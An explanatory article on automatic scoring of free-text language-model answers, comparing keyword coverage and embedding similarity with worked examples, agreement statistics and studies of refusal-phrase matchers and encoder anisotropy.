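# Keyword Matching and Embedding Similarity as Scores for Free-Text Model Answers: Agreement, Divergence and Validity

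## What it takes to score a free-text answer

Free-text scoring is the task of deciding whether an answer that a language model wrote in its own words is correct. Researchers need it for benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions they use to measure and compare models. A program usually has to do the scoring, because a benchmark can collect thousands of answers and people grade slowly. Two of the cheapest programs to run compare the answer with material that an expert prepares once, and neither checks whether the answer is true. The first computes a keyword score, the share of terms on a curated list that appear in the answer. The second uses a reference answer that an expert has written or approved. A neural network turns the model's answer and the reference into lists of numbers called embeddings, and the program computes the embedding similarity, which measures how closely the two lists point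 in the same direction.

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the difficulty of scoring because the model picks a letter and a program compares it with the key. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) notes that their answer space is small, whereas short answers and essays call for interpretation and partial credit. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines grading as testing whether a response belongs to the question's set of correct answers. Multiple choice limits this set to one member, so comparing two strings is enough. In free text, the set contains every paraphrase of every correct answer, so it cannot be listed in full.

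But a model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option from the options alone. On MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of academic knowledge, it was right 41% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Free text removes that shortcut. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 46.4% used free responses for at least some questions. To score answers, 81.3% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, while 17.1% used a language model as judge and 13.0% used human ratings. The reviewed papers stop at 2024, so model judges have probably become more common since.

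Anyone who grades free-text answers soon finds correct ones that are missing from the reference list. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about the foundations of early literacy, reports that many models repeatedly gave a valid synonym that was not among the expected answers. This came to light because the judges were language models that had to justify each verdict; a string comparison alone would have marked the synonym wrong. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) adds that references also tend to miss correct answers that are less specific than the reference, such as a decade instead of a year, and ones that cover only part of a question with several answers.

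An answer can also be partly right. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) scored answers from 0 to 5 by how many of an expert's core teaching points they covered. Graders differ on how complete an answer must be. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, a model judge sometimes failed answers that were factually consistent but underspecified and that a human reader would have passed. The question itself may not make clear how specific an answer should be. When Chandak and colleagues converted two multiple-choice tests to free text, they had to drop more than half of the questions, mostly because this was unclear without the options.

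### The methods

The available methods differ mainly in what they compare. Exact match counts an answer as right only if it has the same characters as the reference, usually after case and punctuation are standardised. Word overlap is the share of words or word sequences that the answer and reference have in common; BLEU, ROUGE, Jaccard and token F1 are all versions of it. The keyword score replaces the full reference with a short list of required terms. Embedding similarity compares one embedding for the whole answer with one for the whole reference, while BERTScore uses embeddings to match each word to its closest word in the other text and averages the matches. A natural language inference (NLI) model classifies whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade answers, with or without the reference, and human grading is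 the standard for judging all the other methods. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, work through most of these methods on one question about the Apollo 11 mission. One candidate answer copies the phrasing of the reference but puts the landing on Mars, and another gives the correct facts in different words. They predict, without reporting measured scores, that word overlap should favour the Mars answer, a good embedding model should favour the paraphrase, and an NLI model should label the Mars answer a contradiction.

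### An example: why ice floats

The methods differ more sharply on the school science question "Why does ice float on water?" The reference answer here is "Ice is less dense than liquid water, because hydrogen bonds hold the frozen molecules in an open lattice." *Water expands upon freezing*, a BCcampus teaching page, gives the same explanation, that the lattice's fixed geometry keeps the molecules from packing closely. An expert might then require three keywords: "less dense" or "lower density"; "hydrogen bond"; and "lattice" or "crystal". Three models answer as follows.

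| | Answer | Correct? | Keywords present |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ice is less dense than liquid water, since hydrogen bonds hold its frozen molecules in an open lattice. | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| B | Water expands as it freezes, so a given volume of ice weighs less than the same volume of water. | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| C | Liquid water is less dense than ice; hydrogen bonds hold the ice in a lattice. | No | 3 of 3 |

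Answer A repeats the reference with trivial changes, so any sensible method should pass it. Answer B correctly describes lower density without naming it. According to Penn State's *Thermal Expansion and Density*, water expands by a little over 9% when it freezes, which is why ice floats. A strict teacher might withhold a mark because B omits hydrogen bonds, but the question asks only why ice floats, and B explains that. Answer C swaps the two substances. Its second half is true, but if its first half were true, ice would sink.

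The keyword score therefore produces a false positive by scoring C, a wrong answer, as right, and a false negative by scoring B, a right answer, as wrong. Adding "expands" to the list would give B some credit but would not fix the score for C, because C applies the words to the wrong substance.

### Validity, reliability and the two uses of a score

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people use it to measure, which here is the correctness of an answer. The same score can be valid for one use and not for another. The keyword score is an excellent measure of whether an answer mentions hydrogen bonds, but on answer C it is a poor measure of whether the answer is right. Reliability is the consistency of a score, meaning whether the same answer gets the same result again from the same grader or a different one. A score can be perfectly reliable and still wrong, as when a keyword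 program gives C three out of three on every run.

Human graders, by contrast, come closer to measuring what everyone wants to measure, but they are less consistent. In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark for comparing human and model reasoning, two people grading the same answers from 0 to 3 gave the identical grade 88.6% of the time. The best of five automatic graders matched a human 87.4% of the time. This is close to the practical ceiling, since a program can't be expected to agree with one person much more often than a second person does. LLM judges are not fully repeatable either. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that model outputs vary between runs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random choice of words. The network also warns that the decision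 to automate pulls evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily, and it recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Checking one automatic score against another is a weaker test, because both may make the same errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* makes this point about LLM judges, noting that averaging several of them cannot remove an error that they all make.

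How valid a score must be depends on its use. Grading single answers is an item-level use, where every false positive or false negative matters. Ranking models is a system-level use, which compares averages over many answers, so some errors don't affect the result. Suppose model X answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and model Y answers 60. A metric that misses a quarter of each model's right answers will report 60 and 45, which keeps the order correct. But if X often paraphrases, and the metric therefore misses half of its right answers and none of Y's, it will report 40 for X and 60 for Y, ranking the worse model first. A ranking therefore requires attention to whether the errors affect the models evenly, which is hard to know in advance. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), a review of automatic metrics for generated text, cites work in which metrics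 did better at system level than on single sentences.

### The statistics of agreement

Studies that compare a metric with human graders report several statistics, and the same metric can do well on one and poorly on another.

Rank correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the answers. It runs from −1 for a reversed order through 0 for no relation to 1 for an identical order. If a person ranks four answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and a metric ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, five of the six pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one is not. Kendall's version of the statistic is therefore (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Spearman's version, which uses the differences between ranks, gives 0.80. A gap like this is normal. In the programming-course study, one set of grades from an LLM judge had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the expert's grades and a Kendall correlation of 0.71. Those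 grades matched the expert's exactly only 55% of the time. Rank correlation ignores the level of the scores, so a metric that scores every answer between 0.7 and 0.9 can have a perfect correlation and still leave no obvious pass mark.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the simplest measure is the percentage on which two graders agree. This flatters a careless grader whenever most answers are right. Cohen's kappa corrects for it by removing the agreement that chance alone would produce:

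κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *Beyond Case Law* supplies real numbers. Its researchers compared the verdicts of an LLM judge with those of human graders, and per 1,000 answers the results were:

| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 612 | 9 |
| Judge: incorrect | 108 | 271 |

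The judge and the humans agreed on 883 of the 1,000 answers. The judge passed 62.1% of the answers and the humans passed 72.0%. Two graders who passed answers at those rates without reading them would agree on 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.553 of them, so kappa is (0.883 − 0.553)/(1 − 0.553) = 0.74. A grader that passed everything would agree with the humans 72% of the time and have a kappa of 0. The two human raters had a kappa of 0.88 with each other.

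*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains that researchers define chance agreement in more than one way, so kappa has closely related measures. Scott's π, which Chandak and colleagues prefer, pools the two graders' pass rates before calculating chance agreement. For the table above, it is also 0.74. For grades on a scale, weighted kappa counts two close grades as partial agreement. The programming-course judge scored 0.655 on that measure.

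The Matthews correlation also runs from −1 to 1 and uses all four cells of such a table. It is the product of the two counts of correct verdicts minus the product of the two counts of errors, divided by a term that keeps the result in range. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient*, recommend it because it is high only when a metric does well in all four cells. The legal judge gets 0.76. Suppose 95 of 100 answers are right, and a metric passes 94 of those and four of the five wrong ones. It agrees with the human graders on 95 answers, but its Matthews correlation is only about 0.3 because it passes most of the wrong answers.

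Kappa and the Matthews correlation both require right-or-wrong verdicts, so a graded score such as embedding similarity needs a pass threshold before they can be computed. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For the keyword score on the three ice answers, there are two right-wrong pairs. Right answer A ties with wrong answer C, which counts as one half, and right answer B scores below C, which counts as zero, so the AUROC is 0.25, below chance. This example only illustrates the arithmetic, because the three answers were hand-picked.

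Cohen's d measures the distance between two averages in units of the standard deviation, the typical spread of the scores. If right answers average a similarity of 0.80 and wrong ones 0.70, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.10, then d is 1. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls these values arbitrary and warns against rigid use. The warning matters for grading because even a "large" effect can leave many errors. If both groups of scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76, so the wrong answer scores higher in roughly one right-wrong pair out of four.

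## How keyword scoring works

The keyword score, which some researchers call keyword coverage, is a single division:

coverage = keywords found in the answer / keywords listed

An answer with two of three required terms has a coverage of about 0.67. To decide whether that answer passes, the benchmark's designer has to choose a pass mark. Tao An's *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026), which compares ways to store long conversations for a chatbot, passes an answer at 0.80 or more. At that mark, a list of up to four terms allows no misses, since three out of four is only 0.75, and a list of five to nine terms allows one. Wang, Zhou and colleagues' *FABLE* (2026), which presents a method for changing facts inside a trained model, instead uses a hit rate that counts an answer only if every key phrase appears in it exactly.

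In the conversation study, An used coverage only for artificial dialogues with planted facts, where the wording of the right content was known in advance. For two public benchmarks, where correct answers can paraphrase the reference, An used an LLM judge, which agreed with human graders on 95 of 100 sampled answers.

### Matching an answer to the list

Most of the design decisions concern what counts as finding a keyword. The program usually begins by normalising the text, or removing differences that should not affect the score. An's program lower-cases everything and strips punctuation. Before normalising, *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a paper on decision-making under uncertainty, keeps only the rest of the line after the last "Final answer:" marker in a reply, so words from the model's reasoning cannot score. Normalising can destroy information. Deleting punctuation turns "1.5" into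 "15", and lower-casing turns "US" into "us", so Al Mahmud, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *A Keyword-Based Technique to Evaluate Broad Question Answer Script*, exempt "US" from lower-casing.

The program then searches for each keyword, either as a substring or as a whole word. A substring search looks for the keyword's characters anywhere in the text, so it finds "ice" inside "lattice". A whole-word search avoids such false matches but misses inflected forms, since "hydrogen bond" does not match "hydrogen bonds". An's formula compares the keywords with the set of single words in the answer. Taken literally, it cannot match a phrase such as "less dense" unless the designer splits the phrase into separate words, and an answer could then match both words even if they appear in different sentences.

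Stemming handles inflection by cutting words down to a common stem, so that "bond", "bonds" and "bonded" all match. It can also match words with different meanings. For example, the widely used Porter stemmer reduces both "universe" and "university" to "univers". Yet it gives "dense" and "density" different stems, so a designer who wants to accept both has to list both.

A synonym group is a set of terms, any one of which earns the credit. The score then counts groups instead of terms. The ice example has a density group, a lattice group and one term, "hydrogen bond", that stands alone. *Free Energy Heuristics* specifies a ready-made dictionary that treats "yes", "true" and "correct" as the same answer.

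Weights let some terms count for more than others. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with lists of criteria, gives the formula:

weighted coverage = sum of the weights of the items found / sum of all the weights

It applies the formula to ResearcherBench, a set of 65 research questions with 931 criteria. Core findings have a weight of 3, supporting points 2, and nice-to-have details 1. Only 14% of the criteria are core findings, so they hold about 23% of the total weight, and a model that covered everything else would still score about 0.77 over the whole set. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) uses the same three weights and gives half credit for a point that an answer covers partly. In both schemes a language model decides whether the answer covers a point, and it may accept other wordings. A keyword program can use the same weights, but it has no obvious way to give half credit,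 because a word is either present or absent.

Finally, a designer can add forbidden terms, which reduce the score or set it to zero. They are meant to catch known wrong answers.

The table below shows these choices applied to the three answers from the ice example. Answer A restates the reference, answer B is correct but uses none of the listed terms, and answer C wrongly gives water the lower density.

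| Scoring rule | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substring search | 3/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 |
| Whole-word search without stemming | 2/3 | 0/3 | 2/3 |
| Whole-word search with stemming | 3/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 |
| Substring search, with "expand" added to the density group | 3/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| As above, with weight 3 for the density group and 1 for the others | 5/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| As above, with "water is less dense" forbidden | 5/5 | 3/5 | 0 |

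With a pass mark of 0.80, a whole-word search without stemming fails A because of a plural "s". B would pass only if the density group had at least 80% of the total weight, and the other two keywords would then hardly matter. The forbidden phrase catches C, but it would also give zero to a correct answer that said "some people think water is less dense than ice, but the opposite is true". It would miss the same mistake in other words, such as "ice is heavier than water for its size".

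### The assumptions behind a list

Keyword scoring measures correctness only if the correct content can be named in just a few ways and any answer that names it also asserts it.

Keyword scoring relies on the listed terms covering the ways people might name an idea. This is reasonable for a drug, a date or a person, but less so for an explanation. Someone can express the lower density of ice by saying that it takes up more room than the water did, that it is lighter for its size, or that water swells as it freezes. An expert who lists "less dense" may think of only one or two of these phrasings, and each one left out of the keyword group produces false negatives.

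The assumption about assertion fails in more ways. Answer C names the right concepts but reverses the relation between them. A model that replies "I'm not sure whether the reason is hydrogen bonds, the lattice or ice being less dense" gets 3 out of 3 without committing to any of them. A bare list of the three terms gets the same score, which leaves the method open to deliberate keyword stuffing.

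Repeating the question can also earn credit, as Rudd and colleagues warn. Their Apollo 11 prompt asks for a summary of the mission's "primary purpose and key outcomes", and their reference answer reuses both phrases. If a designer copied those phrases into the keyword list, a model could score points by repeating the prompt. The simplest precaution is to remove from the list any term that appears in the question, though sometimes such a term is part of the answer.

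Keywords can also match by chance. This mostly happens with short keywords in a substring search, such as "ice" in "lattice" or "heat" in "wheat", and becomes more likely as answers grow longer.

### Curated keywords and word overlap

Wang and colleagues report both a keyword hit rate and a word-overlap score. For the overlap score, they find the longest sequence of reference words that appears in the answer in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divide its length by the length of the reference. Their example reference is "North Island of New Zealand". The answer "North of Zealand" has three of the five words in order, so it scores 0.6. A curated keyword list containing "North Island" and "New Zealand" would give it zero. They extract key phrases for the hit rate because a full reference sentence contains linguistic style as well as facts.

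The ice answers show the same difference. The reference has 18 different words, of which A contains 16, C contains 13 and B contains 5. B's overlap comes from "ice", "water", "less", "than" and "the", none of which explains why ice floats. C scores lower than A because it leaves out words such as "frozen" and "open"; swapping the substances does not lower its score. A keyword list drops most of these incidental words, but the score then depends on which terms the designer keeps.

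The choice of keywords can reverse the order of two answers. Rudd and colleagues' reference for Apollo 11 mentions the Moon landing, the safe return, Armstrong and Aldrin, the lunar samples and the experiments. Suppose one designer lists "Moon", "Armstrong", "Aldrin" and "lunar samples". The wrong answer, which puts the landing on Mars, contains both astronauts' names and gets 2 out of 4, while the correct paraphrase contains only "Moon" and gets 1. Another designer lists "Moon", "return", "samples" or "rocks", and "experiments" or "equipment". With this list, the Mars answer gets 2 and the paraphrase gets 4. Both lists come from the same reference, and neither is obviously careless.

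### Building and checking a list

Designers get their terms from a reference answer, from experts or from a longer text. Experienced AI researchers wrote the ResearcherBench criteria, an average of 14 per question, using insights they drew from reference material, and then put them through a quality review. Al Mahmud and colleagues avoid this work by having a program look up the exam topic on Wikipedia, remove common words and count the rest. For a question about the University of Dhaka, the resulting table includes "through", "than" and "877" alongside "University" and "students", so the method is closer to word overlap than to a curated list. It had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.81 on 100 exam scripts that ten teachers had also marked, but those figures are hard to interpret because the paper does not explain how it turned marks on a scale into hits and misses.

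Rudd and colleagues recommend checking that the required terms are correct, since an error in the list passes directly into the scores. Designers should also run the list on answers that people have already graded and read every disagreement. They should then draw new synonyms from several models' answers, because a list revised from only one model's answers will favour that model's vocabulary.

Strict string comparison can mark correct answers wrong. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) asked 28 models 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, once without the relevant rule and once with it, and marked an answer right only if every field matched the key exactly. In an early version with 25 models, 168 of 3,042 model-question pairs were marked wrong both times. Epstein read the answers behind most of these pairs and found that many were right. Models had written "the entire limb" where the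 key had "entire_limb", "only if clinically necessary" where it had "clinically necessary", and "2–6" with a dash where it had a hyphen. Keyword coverage differs from exact match, but it has the same problem when an answer words something differently from the key.

Epstein replaced the free-text fields of eleven such questions with lists of options and reran the models on them. After the main batch of nine, every model's score without the rule supplied rose by between 0.3 and 4.8 points. On those nine questions, the pairs that were wrong both times fell from 107 to 16. Normalising the text by ignoring case, underscores, dashes and leading articles would have recovered only 25 of the 107, and most of the others were paraphrases that Epstein thinks only a person can judge. Part of the improvement may have occurred because choosing an answer from a list is easier than producing one, and the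 data cannot separate this effect from that of removing scoring errors.

The same benchmark also had an outdated key. For the minimum length of preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever, the key had 10 years, from a 2017 review, although the Australian guideline had changed to 5 years in 2020. With this key, the scorer marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current figure and 8 right for giving the old one. Epstein had recorded a source and a verbatim quotation for each key, and a program rechecked the quotations automatically, but confirming that a source still contains a quotation does not show whether a newer source has replaced it.

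### Refusal phrases

The best-known keyword scorers in AI safety are lists of refusal phrases. To measure how often a model declines requests, researchers use a program that searches each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A reply usually counts as a refusal if it contains any one of them.

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested a matcher of this kind on 4,400 human-labelled replies. The matcher's kappa with the human labels was 0.373, compared with 0.838 for the best judge, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on human labels from the same benchmark. Human annotators averaged 0.905 with one another on a shared sample of 100 replies. The matcher took almost no time to run, but it could not apply the researchers' definition of a refusal, which depends on content. A reply that apologises and then gives real help counts as fulfilling the request, and a reply that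 does not help counts as a refusal even if it contains no apology. Half of the test replies answered requests that the researchers had reworded, translated or encoded. Some models responded to these with nonsense or repeated the request, and both count as refusals even if they contain no refusal phrase.

Phrase lists did better in later comparisons, though still worse than a good judge. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a list of 31 phrases on 200 replies from 32 models. The list's kappa was 0.54, against 0.88 for the language model GPT-4o as a judge and 0.81 between the two human annotators. Of the 57 replies the list flagged, 53 were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals in the sample, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. The patterns in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of cybersecurity requests, erred in the opposite direction.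 They flagged half of the replies, more than the human annotators did, and had a kappa of 0.60. Because phrase lists can undercount or overcount refusals, a researcher cannot correct their refusal rates with a fixed adjustment.

The highest kappa with human labels for phrase matching, 0.80, comes from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where WildGuard, a classifier built for safety judgements, had 0.93. The replies were to prompts from XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that only look harmful. The comparison left out replies on which the annotators disagreed, which are probably the hardest to score. WildGuard had a kappa of only 0.61 in SORRY-Bench, so much of the difference between studies must come from the replies and the definition of refusal. A phrase list's kappa on one set of replies is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

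Where a phrase appears in a reply also affects how reliably it signals a refusal. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a hand check of 67 replies that a refusal filter had flagged. In 54, the phrase opened the reply, and all 54 were refusals. In the other 13, it came later, and four of those were real answers of roughly 500 to 1,350 characters. Accepting only opening phrases would have removed all four false positives but also missed nine refusals. The check covered only flagged replies, so it gives no estimate of how many refusals the filter missed.

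*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) restricts matching to the start of a reply, but its list includes "no," and "no.", so a plain negative answer to a yes-or-no question would count as a refusal. Keyword lists misclassify some other replies no matter which part of the text is searched. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used a language model with written criteria to label 7,376 replies, partly because simple keyword matching fails on edge cases. For example, its criteria count a reply as a refusal if it opens with "I must clarify" and never gives an answer.

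A keyword list can still work well on the kind of text it was designed for. *RULE* (2025), a method for making a model forget chosen material, trains the model to decline questions about it. The keyword patterns it uses to detect refusals agreed with human labels on more than 95% of replies sampled from that training. They count "I'm not sure about that" as a refusal, which suits a model that is supposed to have forgotten something. In a test of harmful requests, a model could say the same words and then answer in full.

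## How embedding similarity scoring works

Embedding similarity scoring uses a neural network called an encoder to compare the answer with the reference, so nobody has to foresee the wording of a correct answer. Answer B in the ice example contained none of the keywords but could still score well. However, the score depends on which texts the encoder's developers trained it to place close together, and the same score can mean different things with different encoders.

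### From text to score

The encoder splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers that adjust each one based on the tokens around it. The resulting vectors are contextual, so "lattice" gets a different vector in a sentence about ice than in one about garden fences.

An answer with 20 tokens now has 20 vectors, and pooling combines them into one. *Sentence-BERT* (2019), which adapted the language model BERT to produce embeddings of whole sentences, describes three ways to pool. Mean pooling averages the vectors, max pooling takes the largest value in each dimension, and marker pooling keeps only the vector of a special marker that the encoder adds to the start of the text. Mean pooling is the default there and in many later encoders.

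The program then computes the cosine of the angle between the two pooled vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v multiplies the numbers at the same position in the two vectors and adds up the results. The length ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in u. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions.

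Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a reference has two tokens with the vectors (5, 2) and (3, 4). Their mean, (4, 3), is the reference's embedding. An answer has two tokens with the vectors (1, 5) and (5, 3), so its embedding is (3, 4). Both embeddings have length 5, so the cosine is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. If the answer's embedding were (6, 8), twice as long in the same direction, the cosine would still be 0.96. An answer with the embedding (−3, 4) would score 0.

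Pooling loses information. Two tokens that both had the vector (4, 3) would produce the same embedding as the reference, though neither matches either of the reference's tokens. In a long answer, averaging also dilutes the key sentence with everything around it. Text beyond the encoder's length limit doesn't affect the embedding. The limit is 384 word pieces by default for *all-mpnet-base-v2*, a widely used encoder with 768 numbers per embedding, according to its Hugging Face model card.

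### What the encoder learns to call related

BERT and similar language models learn to predict missing words, which does not by itself make the cosine between their pooled vectors a good measure of similarity. Developers therefore usually continue the training with pairs of related texts. In contrastive training, the encoder receives a batch of pairs and has to pick out each text's true partner from the other texts in the batch. For a text a with partner b, it tries to reduce this quantity:

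loss = −log [ exp(cos(a, b)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(a, x)/τ) ]

The sum covers b and all the other candidates x. The temperature τ is a small number that sets how strongly differences in cosine affect the loss. The loss falls when a moves closer to b or away from the other texts. *SemCSE* (2025), which trains encoders on summaries of scientific abstracts, describes two results of this training: alignment, where related texts lie close together, and uniformity, where embeddings spread evenly through the space.

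The developers define "related" through the pairs they collect. The card for all-mpnet-base-v2 lists 1.17 billion pairs. About 726 million (62%) come from Reddit and match a comment with the discussion it replies to, as *A Repository of Conversational Datasets* (2019) describes. Another 169 million link scientific papers by citation. Others match a question with an answer or with a duplicate of the same question. The developers sampled these datasets using weights they chose, so the totals are only a rough guide to how much each dataset influenced the encoder.

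Hardly any of these pairs depend on the second text being true. A Reddit reply such as "No, it's the other way round" forms a pair just as an agreeing reply does, and a paper can cite another in order to refute it. Right and wrong answers to a question both look like replies people would write. The score therefore measures relatedness as the training pairs defined it, and correctness affects it only to the extent that correct answers happen to resemble the reference more.

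Developers can make the training data better reflect correctness. *SimCSE* (2021) used pairs in which one sentence entails the other as related texts, and contradictions as "hard negatives", similar-looking texts that the encoder must learn to place far apart. Only 277,230 of the training pairs for all-mpnet-base-v2, about 0.02%, come from natural language inference datasets of this kind.

### SemScore, the plain form of the method

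Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) tested the simplest version in *SEMSCORE*. They embedded each model response and its human-written reference with all-mpnet-base-v2 and used the cosine similarity of the two embeddings as the score. One of their examples shows why they wanted an alternative to word overlap. The reference for greeting someone who has arrived safely was "Glad you made it safe and sound," and a model wrote "Thank goodness you arrived without any issues." A human gave the model's response the top rating, but its ROUGE-L score, which is based on the longest shared word sequence, was only 0.143.

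The test covered 12 models and 252 instructions. People rated each response from A to D, and the researchers compared each model's average rating with its average score on each metric. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so each metric's Kendall correlation can be converted into the number of pairs it put in the wrong order.

| Metric | Kendall | Pearson | Model pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
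| SemScore (sentence-embedding cosine) | 0.879 | 0.970 | 4 of 66 |
| BERTScore | 0.848 | 0.944 | 5 of 66 |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 0.788 | 0.933 | 7 of 66 |

All three metrics did well on Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and SemScore's lead over BERTScore amounts to one pair of models. The task was also fairly easy, because the models ranged from GPT-4 to base models not trained to follow instructions. One expert did most of the new rating, and a second checked a sample. These are system-level results, so they do not show how often SemScore was right about a single answer. The researchers did not set a pass mark or test curated keywords.

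Aynetdinov and Akbik also computed the sentence-embedding cosine with DeBERTa, the network they used for BERTScore. Its Kendall correlation with the human ratings was 0.870 with mean pooling but only 0.756, below ROUGE-L, with marker pooling. They recommend that anyone who reports a SemScore from a different encoder name that encoder, and reports should also name the pooling method.

Their claim that negative scores indicate opposite meaning is less convincing, because contrastive training mostly pushes apart randomly drawn texts. Nothing in that training would place "ice is less dense than water" and "ice is denser than water" at opposite ends of the scale.

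### BERTScore, which matches word by word

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, skip the pooling. They keep the contextual vector of every token and compute the cosine between each token in the answer and each token in the reference. Every token then takes its best match in the other text:

- precision = the average best match over the answer's tokens
- recall = the average best match over the reference's tokens
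- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "ice floats", the answer is "ice stays up", and the cosines are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | ice | stays | up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ice** | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| **floats** | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The best matches for the reference's two tokens score 0.95 and 0.70, so recall, their average, is 0.825. The best matches for the answer's three tokens score 0.95, 0.60 and 0.70, so precision is 0.75, and F1 is about 0.79. Precision falls when an answer adds words that have no counterpart in the reference, and recall falls when the answer leaves something out. A single cosine between two pooled vectors combines both faults in one number.

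Several tokens in an answer can match the same reference token, so an answer that repeats one good word loses little precision. Word order affects the score only through the contextual vectors. Zhang and colleagues also offer an option that gives rare words more weight, so "lattice" counts for more than "the". Like the sentence-embedding cosine, BERTScore can reward a paraphrase. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", an error that Zhang and colleagues set out to fix. But they tested BERTScore on machine translation and image captions, where a candidate is supposed to carry the same content as the reference. A correct answer to an open question may share much less with its reference.

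### Why a raw cosine has no fixed meaning

Two unrelated texts can have a cosine similarity close to 0 with one encoder and above 0.9 with another, so a cosine of 0.85 does not mean that two texts are 85% similar.

In many language models, the vectors crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found this in almost every layer of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. In GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine between two words was almost 1. A large number in the same position of both vectors can cause this. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite second numbers, but their cosine is 99/101 ≈ 0.98 because the first number dominates. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traced the effect in real models to a few such "rogue" dimensions.

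*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports the average cosine of randomly paired texts for 19 encoders, five of which are listed below.

| Encoder | Contrastive training | Mean cosine of random pairs | Variance in the largest single dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | No | 0.954 | 8.4% |
| E5-large | Yes | 0.696 | 0.2% |
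| BGE-large | Yes | 0.308 | 0.2% |
| all-mpnet-base | Yes | 0.016 | 0.3% |

The last two columns describe different problems. A high average for random pairs makes scores hard to interpret but can leave their order intact. Variance concentrated in a few dimensions also distorts the order, because those dimensions dominate the score. Parupudi classed an encoder as crowded if one dimension held more than 1% of the variance. On seven datasets of human-labelled sentence pairs, the average Spearman correlation between cosine and the labels was 0.602 for the ten well-spread encoders and 0.324 for the nine crowded ones. E5-large is well-spread even though its random pairs average about 0.70.

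Hugging Face's *E5-large* card states that the model's cosines fall between about 0.7 and 1.0 because the developers trained it with a temperature of 0.01. A reply in the discussion *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity* gives 0.05 as the default for the sentence-transformers library. If the true partner's cosine is 0.05 higher than a competitor's, the loss formula gives the partner 2.7 times the competitor's weight at a temperature of 0.05 and 148 times at 0.01. At 0.01, small gaps are therefore enough to satisfy the training objective, and the encoder never has to spread unrelated texts across the full scale.

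Users regularly see high cosine scores for unrelated texts. In the discussion *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a user reports a cosine of 0.79 between "armadillo" and "read" and 0.85 between "beautiful" and "wound". The model's account replied that only the relative order of scores matters. That is enough for a search engine, which only has to put the best documents first, but a benchmark that passes or fails single answers needs a cut-off, so its designers need to know what the score levels mean.

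### The 99% result

*Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, February 2026) is a cautionary example. The researchers asked four open models 11,515 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit and compared each answer with a summary of the human replies. A separate run of one of the four models wrote the summaries. The similarity score was the cosine between mean-pooled RoBERTa-large embeddings of the answer and the summary. Every model's average was between 99.10% and 99.51%, while BLEU-1, which measures single-word overlap, was between 0.57% and 7.58%. The researchers concluded that the models preserve meaning while using almost entirely different words.

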